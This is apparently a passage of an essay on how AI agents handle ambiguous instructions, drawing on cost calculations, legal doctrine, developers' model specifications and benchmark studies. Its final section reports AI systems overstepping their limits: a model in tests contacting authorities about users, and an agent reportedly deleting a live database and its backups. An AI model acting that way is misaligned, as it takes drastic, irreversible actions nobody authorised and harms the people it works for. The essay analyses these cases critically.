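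They also distinguish unclear requests from impossible ones. If no flat meets both the group's budget and its commuting time limit, asking which matters more won't create one. The agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the limits, such as a slightly higher rent.

Before an agent does only what both readings of an instruction require, it should check that this part is worth doing on its own, because half a job can be worse than none. Suppose a principal tells an agent to move the March invoices to the archive, and there are two archives. Both readings require taking the invoices out of the current folder, but if the agent did only that, the invoices would be in neither the folder nor an archive. Similarly, in *Oswald v. Allen*, enforcing the sale only for the coins both parties understood it to cover would have been unfair to the buyer.

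**Whether an answer can come in time.** Wang and colleagues model a person who oversees several agents and checks on them only occasionally. An agent in their model can submit a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also keep looking for the answer itself, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the person replies. They show that an agent with other work can be better off asking earlier, because the person may reply before that work runs out. An agent with nothing else to do loses time either way.

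### Reasons to narrow and reasons to decline

The best argument for narrowing is that the principal plainly wanted something done. A person who says "delete the old logs" almost certainly wants at least the oldest logs deleted, and an agent that deletes nothing has ignored the part of the instruction it understood. Courts reason the same way when they apply a law about a "child" to someone who attacked a nine-year-old.

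*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when software is uncertain about a user's goals. It describes LookOut, a program that read a user's emails and tried to add the meetings they mentioned to a calendar. If LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the user to pick the slot, which saved the user some work without committing anyone to a meeting.

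The best argument for declining is that an instruction may be too vague to narrow. An agent that picks one of several unrelated meanings of "sort it out" has decided for itself what the principal's rule is, much like a judge who has to complete a very vague statute. Even if the choice is sensible, the principal didn't make it, and the agent's confident report may lead them to assume that no choice was necessary.

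Declining to follow a vague instruction also does less harm than striking down a vague statute, because the principal can often rewrite the instruction quickly, as a judge can rewrite an unclear injunction. Congress may take years to replace a statute, if it ever does.

One of these arguments applies mostly to instructions with a clear common part, and the other to instructions without one. They conflict when an agent can find a common part only by being inventive, as Justice Scalia thought the Court had been when it limited "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks. A useful test is whether the principal would recognise the agent's narrow version as part of what the words meant. Bribery probably passes that test, and so does deleting the oldest logs.

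### Constructed example: "Delete the old logs"

This example and the next one are constructed, and their costs are in arbitrary units.

A principal tells an agent to "delete the old logs" on a server and then goes offline. The agent concludes that "old" could plausibly mean more than 365, 180, 90 or 30 days old.

| Age of log | If "old" means over 365 days | Over 180 days | Over 90 days | Over 30 days |
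|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 days | Delete | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| 200 days | Keep | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| 100 days | Keep | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| 40 days | Keep | Keep | Keep | Delete |

Each broader reading permits every deletion that the narrower ones do, so the agent has permission under all four to delete the logs over 365 days old. Suppose the harm from a wrong deletion is 100, since nobody can recover the logs. The harm from declining is 5, because the disk stays nearly full and the principal has to write again. The harm from leaving part of the job unfinished is 1.

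If one of the four readings is right, narrowing can't delete anything the principal wanted to keep, but it might if the agent never listed the right reading. For example, the company may have just replaced a server, and "the old logs" may mean the logs from the old machine, whatever their age. Deleting year-old logs from the new server would then be a mistake.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of something like this. The expected cost of narrowing is

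0.02 × 100 + 1 = 3,

which is less than the 5 for declining. For simplicity, this charges the full 1 for unfinished work every time, although the agent will have finished the job if the principal did mean 365 days. If the chance of an unlisted reading is 6 per cent, the cost becomes

0.06 × 100 + 1 = 7,

and declining is better. The two options are equal at 4 per cent.

A bolder guess would be much worse than either. Suppose the four listed readings split the remaining 98 per cent probability equally. An agent that deleted everything over 90 days old would then have a 51 per cent chance of losing 100, because it would be wrong if the principal meant 180 days, 365 days or something unlisted.

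So once the agent has found the narrowest reading, it should look for signs that the listed readings may all be wrong. It could check whether anyone has recently retired a server, or whether the company must keep some logs for a lawsuit. These checks matter more than working out whether 90 days is more likely than 180.

### Constructed example: "Sort out the storage account"

Another principal tells an agent to "sort out the storage account", an online account where a team keeps its files. The agent finds four readings:

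| Reading | Probability |
|---|---|
| Delete duplicate files | 40% |
| Buy more space | 30% |
| Restrict who can open the files | 20% |
| Move the files to another provider | 10% |

The four readings have no change to the account in common. Under any of them, the agent may look at the files, which might help it understand the instruction but doesn't get any of the work done. Since there is no narrower version to carry out, the agent can only guess, ask or decline.

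The agent's best guess is to delete the duplicates, but this is wrong 60 per cent of the time. Some of the files may be backups that the team made deliberately. If the deletion is permanent and a mistake counts as a loss of 100, guessing has an expected loss of 0.6 × 100 = 60. Declining is far better because its loss is only 5.

Now suppose that the provider keeps deleted files for thirty days and that having to undo a mistake is a loss of 4. The expected loss from guessing is then 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, less than the loss from declining, even though the agent is no surer what the principal meant. An agent therefore can't decide whether to act from its probability of being right alone.

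The figure of 2.4 is correct only if somebody notices every mistake within the thirty days. If one mistake in ten goes unnoticed until later, the average loss per mistake is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 100 = 13.6. The expected loss from guessing then rises to about 8.2, and declining is again the better choice. An agent that relies on being able to undo an action therefore has to tell the principal promptly what it did and how long there is to reverse it.

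Even when little is at stake, an agent may lack the authority to act. Under the decision framework in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an agent that doesn't know whether it has authorisation may ask for it, but may not change anything in the outside world until it knows. The agent may also offer help that the user can reject, such as a draft. In this example, it could list the duplicates and leave the deleting to the principal.

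The framework is right to treat authority separately from cost. Otherwise an agent could justify almost any small intrusion by calculating that the principal would probably not mind. The low cost of 2.4 is a good reason for principals to permit reversible guesses in advance, perhaps with the standing instruction "try anything you can undo". Without such permission, the agent should prepare the change and wait. Neither the principal nor the agent may delete somebody else's files, however low the calculated cost.

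### When a question is worth asking

In both examples, asking a question is the best option if it has a loss of 1 and gets an answer, because the agent can then do the whole job correctly. The best alternative has a loss of 3 or 5 in the logs example and 5 or 2.4 in the storage example.

The principal may not answer, however. Let *a* be the chance of an answer in time, *q* the cost of the question, and *F* the cost of what the agent would otherwise do. If the agent asks, it pays *q* for certain and falls back on *F* only if no answer comes. Its expected cost is *q* + (1 − *a*)*F*. This is less than *F* when

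*aF* > *q*.

The agent should ask when the chance of getting an answer, multiplied by the loss the answer would prevent, is greater than the loss caused by asking. The table applies this test to the examples.

| Situation | Cost of acting | Cost of declining | Better option without an answer | Least chance of an answer that justifies a question costing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, 2% chance of an unlisted reading | 3 | 5 | Narrow | 33% |
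| Logs, 6% chance | 7 | 5 | Decline | 20% |
| Storage, permanent mistakes | 60 | 5 | Decline | 20% |
| Storage, reversible mistakes, with permission to guess | 2.4 | 5 | Guess | 42% |

An agent that would otherwise decline should ask, even if it will probably get no reply, because asking takes little effort and declining has fairly serious drawbacks here.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a more general version of the same idea in *Value of Information*. Their agent estimates how probable each possible intention is, considers the possible answers to a question, and calculates how much those answers would improve its final choice on average. It asks only if the improvement is worth more than the user's effort. They criticise agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, because the same amount of doubt matters more in a medical diagnosis than in a guessing game.

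They tested this by combining the two, with 1 point for correctly guessing an animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis. When each question deducted 0.01 points, their agent scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best agent with a fixed confidence level. Across all tasks and deductions, their method matched or beat the best manually adjusted alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers had set the points in advance. A principal who says "sort out the storage account" doesn't specify how much a correct result is worth or how much to deduct for a question, so in practice an agent has to guess those values too.

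The burden a question places on the user also varies. Wang and colleagues separately count the interruption, the time it takes to answer and the delay to the task. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) penalizes a question more if it demands a lot of the user or if the agent had little reason to ask it. "How many days of logs should I keep?" takes a few seconds to answer, but "Please review these 4,000 files" might burden the user more than declining would.

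An answer may also carry little information. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, but a user who has approved fifty may approve the next without reading it. Pochampally separates questions that seek permission from questions that seek a missing fact. If the agent doesn't know what "old" means, it should ask for the number of days, because a "yes" to "May I delete the old logs?" wouldn't tell it which logs count as old.

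### The general rule and Chow's rule

The choice between acting and declining in both examples follows from one inequality. Let *e* be the probability that the agent's act is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong act, *u* the cost of unfinished work and *d* the cost of declining. Acting costs *eL* + *u* on average, so an agent that has authority to act should do so if *eL* + *u* < *d*, or

*e* < (*d* − *u*) / *L*.

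For the logs, this gives (5 − 1)/100, or 4 per cent, the break-even point found above. For the storage account with permanent mistakes, where a correct guess leaves nothing unfinished, the limit is 5 per cent, but the best guess is wrong 60 per cent of the time.

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out a rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters. The system gives its most probable answer if the probability is high enough, and otherwise rejects the case, perhaps so that a person can look at it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple version in which a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a rejection as a loss of *c*. The system should answer only if its probability of being right is more than 1 − *c*, so if *c* is 0.2, it needs to be more than 80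 per cent sure. The storage agent, with a loss of 5 for declining and 100 for a permanent mistake, needs to be more than 95 per cent sure.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that the rule makes sense only if declining carries a higher penalty than a correct answer and a lower one than a mistake. If declining has a higher penalty than a mistake, it is better to answer every time. This happens in the storage example when the agent can undo mistakes, because the penalty is 5 for declining and only 4 for a mistake.

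Chow's systems choose one answer or none, whereas an agent can sometimes carry out the part that several answers share. Narrowing therefore works when the agent is much surer about an act than about what the instruction means. If the four listed readings of the instruction about the logs are equally likely, each has a probability of 24.5 per cent, and a system that had to name the right one would reject the case. The agent only needs to know whether the principal wanted the year-old logs deleted. Under all four readings, the principal did, and their probabilities add up to 98 per cent, so the agent can delete those logs.

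Horvitz added a third option, asking the user, to the choice between acting and doing nothing. LookOut estimated the probability that a user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was in the middle, and opened the calendar if it was high. The thresholds depended on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on something else, so LookOut required a higher probability before opening one. LookOut offered help that nobody had requested, and doing nothing was often what the user wanted. A principal who gives an agent an instruction wants something, so declining always has a downside in these examples.

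All these rules are weak in that they depend on accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the probabilities exactly, which never happens in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and recommends separate thresholds for different classes of case. An agent could similarly require more certainty before deleting a file than before moving one.

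The chance of an unlisted reading is especially hard to estimate, because the agent is judging how likely it is to have missed something. It might reasonably put the chance anywhere between 2 and 6 per cent. The expected loss from narrowing would then be between 3 and 7, with the loss from declining in the middle of that range, so more arithmetic wouldn't show which is better. The agent could move the year-old logs to a folder from which the principal can restore them, if the instruction allows that and the disk has room. If not, it should leave them alone and ask the principal in one line how many days of logs to keep.

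## What developers tell models to do, and what models do

OpenAI publishes a long document, the Model Spec, on how it wants its AI models to behave, and Anthropic publishes one that it calls a constitution. Both companies use these documents in training. They also have to deal with unclear instructions from users and sometimes from developers.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI introduced the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI explained that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The update also revised the guidance on side effects, according to a release note copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

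Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version of the Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in a difficult case. This is a weakness when instructions are unclear, because a model would get most of the easy cases right anyway.

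OpenAI's principles for agents date from September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* compared an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The October version of the Spec set out the principles in detail (OpenAI, 2025).

Under that version, a model in conversation should mostly guess and state its assumptions. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that there are other Rochesters. But if a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, the model should ask which of three teams the user means, unless its memory shows that the user follows the San Francisco Giants.

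OpenAI's advice for agents is more cautious. When an agent doesn't know what the user wants, it should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. If a user asks a model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails, OpenAI wants the model to offer to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails so that the user can recover them.

If the agent is still unsure, it may make reasonable assumptions if the result is acceptable "across plausible scenarios" and avoids significant risks the user hasn't approved. This is close to the rule that an agent should do only what every plausible reading authorises. Under either rule, an agent told to "delete the old logs" could delete the year-old ones, as long as it had considered the right readings.

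OpenAI also treated authority separately from cost. An agent and its user should agree on which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks a model to plan and book a trip to London. The model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, then waits for the user's approval. The agent may not leave the agreed scope even if that seems to be in the user's best interest.

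An agent needn't ask permission for steps logically necessary to carry out a request, much as a human agent may do what is incidental to a job. OpenAI also warned against a scope so narrow that people get used to approving everything.

| Situation | What the October 2025 Spec recommends | Closest legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| An agent doesn't know what the user wants | Choose the course with the lowest expected irreversible cost | Enforcing only the core |
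| An action goes beyond what the request clearly implies | Ask first | The broker who should have telephoned |
| The model can't carry out part of its instructions | Say so, and follow the rest | Severance |
| The model has no way to proceed | Refuse | Voiding the rule |
| Two of OpenAI's own highest-level rules conflict | Do nothing | Giving effect to neither rule |

Doing nothing, the default in the last row, is safer than it looks. OpenAI said that its highest-level rules mostly prohibit things, so a model that does nothing will usually comply with all of them. Doing nothing would be a poor default if two rules required conflicting actions.

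The Spec comes closest to separating an unclear instruction from one too vague to follow in its passage on clarifying questions. It says a model should typically attempt the task unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is "too ambiguous or difficult with available information". OpenAI didn't define "too ambiguous". A model could reasonably apply the phrase to an instruction with two clear readings, such as one that could refer to either of two archives, or to "sort out the storage account", whose possible readings have nothing in common. The model can resolve the first with one short question, but the second may need a new instruction.

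For factual questions, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking fits Chow's rule, but it doesn't carry over directly to actions, where some mistakes are easy to undo.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its constitution covers how Claude should balance the interests of its principals, which are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on its models and the people who use them. It also includes heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. Anthropic may add more specific guidelines, but these should never conflict with the constitution.

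In the text it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and to look for the goal behind it. If a business gives Claude conflicting instructions, one permissive and one cautious, Claude should generally follow the cautious one. Claude should be especially careful before a destructive action, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. On a long task, it should look for ways to ask a question without stopping all its other work.

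Where Anthropic's constitution for Claude is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to use the interpretation that makes the document most coherent. A judge who did this with a vague criminal statute would be completing the legislature's work, which Justice Gorsuch objected to in *Davis*. His objection is weaker here because nobody goes to prison as a result of Claude's interpretation. But a model that always looks for the most coherent interpretation will nearly always find one, and the constitution has no separate test for when a principle is too vague to apply.

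### How much models disagree about a rule

Developers use written principles to train models as well as to instruct finished ones. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a randomly chosen principle. A model then judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and the developer uses those judgments as a training signal. If the judging model interprets "harm" as physical injury in one case and as hurt feelings in the next, the signal will be inconsistent.

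He and colleagues measured how large this problem is. They took 56 principles from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution and reworded each as a rule that an answer must follow. Their test cases came from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. They kept the English conversations of medium length, about 166,000, and drew 5,000 at random. Five openly available models, two from the Qwen family, two from Gemma and one from Llama, served as judges, each deciding whether the chatbot's answer complied with a rule.

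They measured disagreement by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who give verdict *y*, then the entropy is

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*).

With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, *D* is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. For a panel of five, which can't split evenly, *D* is 0 for a unanimous vote, about 0.72 for four against one, and about 0.97 for three against two.

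For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The panel disagreed most often about two rules, in more than 85 per cent of cases. One required an answer to recognise a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

That figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the conversations. If somebody asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula, it is hard to tell whether the answer shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit. One judge may decide that a harmless answer complies, while another decides that it shows no such desire. They disagree about how to treat a rule that doesn't address spreadsheets, not about what benefits humanity. He and his colleagues point out that Constitutional AI doesn't check whether a principle applies to a case before asking a model to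 judge it.

They also tested whether the judges lean towards narrow or broad readings. They asked each model to apply a rule narrowly, by its text, and broadly, by its purpose. Where the two verdicts were opposite, they checked which one matched the verdict the model gave without guidance. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, most strongly for rules on minimising existential risks and on supporting life, liberty and personal security. Most models read a few other rules narrowly, including one against offending non-Western cultures.

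The rules with the strongest lean are duties to act, which an agent ought to read narrowly. OpenAI seems to have anticipated the danger of a broad reading. Its October 2025 Spec lets a model consider the company's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but forbids it to act directly on that aim unless explicitly told to.

### Prescribing a method of interpretation

The first remedy that He and colleagues tried leaves a rule unchanged and tells every judge how to read it. They wrote twelve strategies based on American legal practice. Two were the narrow and broad methods, and ten came from more specific canons, the rules of thumb that courts use to interpret statutes. They applied the strategies to the five rules that had divided the panel most, using all 5,000 conversations.

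For each of the five rules, the judges' disagreement, measured by average entropy, was the highest or close to the highest of the thirteen conditions when they had no strategy. Almost any strategy reduced disagreement over a rule about minimising unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

The paper's theoretical reason to expect this is that a smaller set of permitted strategies can't produce more disagreement than a larger one. That is true if every judge applies the same strategy identically, but not in general. Suppose eleven of the twelve strategies lead to "complies" and one leads to "violates", so entropy is about 0.41. If a developer then permits only the dissenting strategy and one of the others, entropy rises to 1. A developer who wants consistency therefore has to test a strategy on the rule in question. Agreeing in principle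 to read rules by their text won't be enough, as the justices' opinions in *Davis* also suggest.

### Rewriting the rule

The second remedy changes a rule's wording, as a legislature might. The researchers had a single judge, one of the Qwen models, apply each of the twelve strategies in turn. They chose the five rules on which the twelve readings differed most. For each rule, they collected conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, meaning that at least four of the twelve readings disagreed with the rest.

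A smaller Qwen model then proposed new wordings in one of two ways. In the simpler one, it saw three of the difficult conversations and wrote ten revisions. The researchers kept the revision with the lowest entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping when a round improved on the last by less than 0.01. In the other, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement among the readings and for staying close to the original text. They tested the new wordings on the 5,000 conversations they had held out.

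| Original rule | Selected revision | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include no content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
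| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72 to 95 per cent. Seven people compared the wordings, and for each revision in the table, most found no substantial change in meaning.

However, the first three revisions make an important change by turning a duty to do something into a prohibition. Every reader can agree that an answer about a spreadsheet complies with a rule against promoting torture, but it is unclear whether the answer "opposes" torture. In effect, the revision limits the rule to a clearer part of what it covered and gives up the rest. For example, a neutral answer to a question about the history of slavery would satisfy the new rule but perhaps not the old one. The paper acknowledges that the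 two wordings of the torture rule differ in this way, though its discussion swaps the original and the revision.

The last two revisions are harder to explain. "Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks" seems about as vague as "minimise long-term risks", yet entropy fell almost to zero. Perhaps the new wording leads the model to give the same verdict on nearly every ordinary conversation, whichever strategy it uses. That would lower entropy without making the rule easier to apply to a case that involves a long-term risk.

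He and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule means what its author intended. The experiment also used only one judge model. Twelve readings by one model are probably more alike than readings by twelve different models would be, so another model might still interpret the new wording differently.

### A vagueness test for AI principles

The proposal by He and colleagues to borrow the void-for-vagueness doctrine is only one sentence long. Their two related proposals are that developers could screen out absurd principles and, when two principles truly contradict each other, apply neither.

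Such a screen would be most useful when many people contribute. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise in which about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. One statement was that an AI must protect its own existence at all costs, and others contradicted one another. A developer can reject a statement at that stage without removing protection from anyone, because no model relies on it yet.

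The paper doesn't specify how a developer would recognise a principle that is too vague. Entropy is the obvious candidate, and a developer could reject any principle whose average exceeds some limit. But this would confuse a rule that has no core with one that merely has many borderline cases. In this constructed example, three judges apply two rules to four answers:

| Answer | Judges who think it breaks the first rule | Judges who think it breaks the second rule |
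|---|---|---|
| W | A, B and C | None |
| X | B and C | A and B |
| Y | C | C |
| Z | None | None |

Each rule produces two unanimous verdicts and two that split two to one, so the average entropy is 0.46 for both. But the first rule is much better. All three judges condemn W, so a developer could keep the rule for answers like W. The judges differ only in strictness, since B condemns every answer that A condemns, and C condemns every answer that B condemns. Under the second rule, no answer is condemned by all three judges, and C condemns an answer that the others accept while accepting one that they condemn, so the judges don't seem to be applying the same standard.

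So disagreement alone shows only that a rule has doubtful cases. To find out whether it also has clear ones, a developer should write answers that ought to be flagrant violations and see whether the judges agree on those. Random conversations are a poor test because few involve anything close to torture or existential risk. If the judges still disagree, the developer should ask for their reasons. Judges who estimate the same risk differently suggest that the rule is vague but still usable, whereas judges who disagree about what to estimate have the problem the Supreme Court found in *Johnson*.

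Unanimity doesn't prove that a principle has a core either, because models trained on similar text may share a reading that the author never intended. The panel's votes are therefore better evidence against a principle than for it.

### Whether models hold back

A developer's document describes how the developer wants a model to behave, but the model may behave differently. OpenAI said in 2025 that its production models did "not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it.

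AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tests more directly whether models recognise a question they can't settle. It combines 20 datasets, and many of the questions have no good answer because they ask about something nobody knows, rest on a false premise, leave out information the model needs, or don't make clear what the user wants. A model is marked correct on such a question if it declines to give a definite answer.

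The researchers tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at declining to answer. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24 per cent worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science. One possible explanation is that this training mostly uses problems with a correct answer, so a model learns that there is always an answer to find. A carefully written prompt made models decline more often but didn't remove the problem.

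These models are now well out of date, so the numbers may not describe current agents. The test also involved questions, and a user can ignore a bad answer more easily than recover a deleted file. But the finding about reasoning matters for agents because it suggests that a model can get better at a task without getting better at noticing when the task is poorly specified.

Agents also have to fill in many details themselves, and OpenAI expects them to do so while controlling the effects on the outside world. A test should therefore not reward an agent for declining every incomplete instruction. It should include pairs of tasks, one where the missing detail is harmless and one where it is decisive, and count a needless refusal as a failure too.

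### Two drastic actions

In 2025 Anthropic reported that in tests its model Claude Opus 4 had sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it detected something it considered egregiously immoral. In these tests the model had tools such as email and had been told something like "take initiative". He et al. note that Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained the model to do this. They suggest that a principle about choosing what is less risky for humanity might encourage such behaviour, but concede that a causal link is difficult to establish.

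An instruction to take initiative gives a model power with almost no detail about how to use it. It might mean that the model should finish the assigned work without asking about details, suggest improvements, or act on its own moral views. All three readings allow the model to raise a concern with the user, but only the last allows it to write to the police. The agent would have avoided the error by following the third step of the procedure for unclear instructions, which is to look for acts that every reading authorises. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec addresses the same danger with a flat rule against models enforcing law or morality on their own initiative.

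The flat rule is easier to follow and probably better for now, but a model that never reports anything will stay silent even when almost everyone would want it to report. The procedure gives the same result unless the principal has clearly authorised a report, so the two differ less than they first seem to.

In the other incident, at PocketOS, an agent with a task in the testing copy reportedly deleted the live database and its backups. The first step, listing what the instruction left open, would have been enough here. The agent would have had to list the environment, and would have found that every plausible reading covered the testing copy and at most a very strained one covered the live database.

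If the agent had missed that, a later check could still have limited the damage. OpenAI recommends backing up the current state and doing a trial run before an irreversible step. Neither precaution would have clarified what the principal meant. A deletion that also removes the backups leaves no way to correct a misunderstanding, so the agent needed clear, specific permission for it. A general instruction to do a task in the testing copy plainly didn't give that permission.
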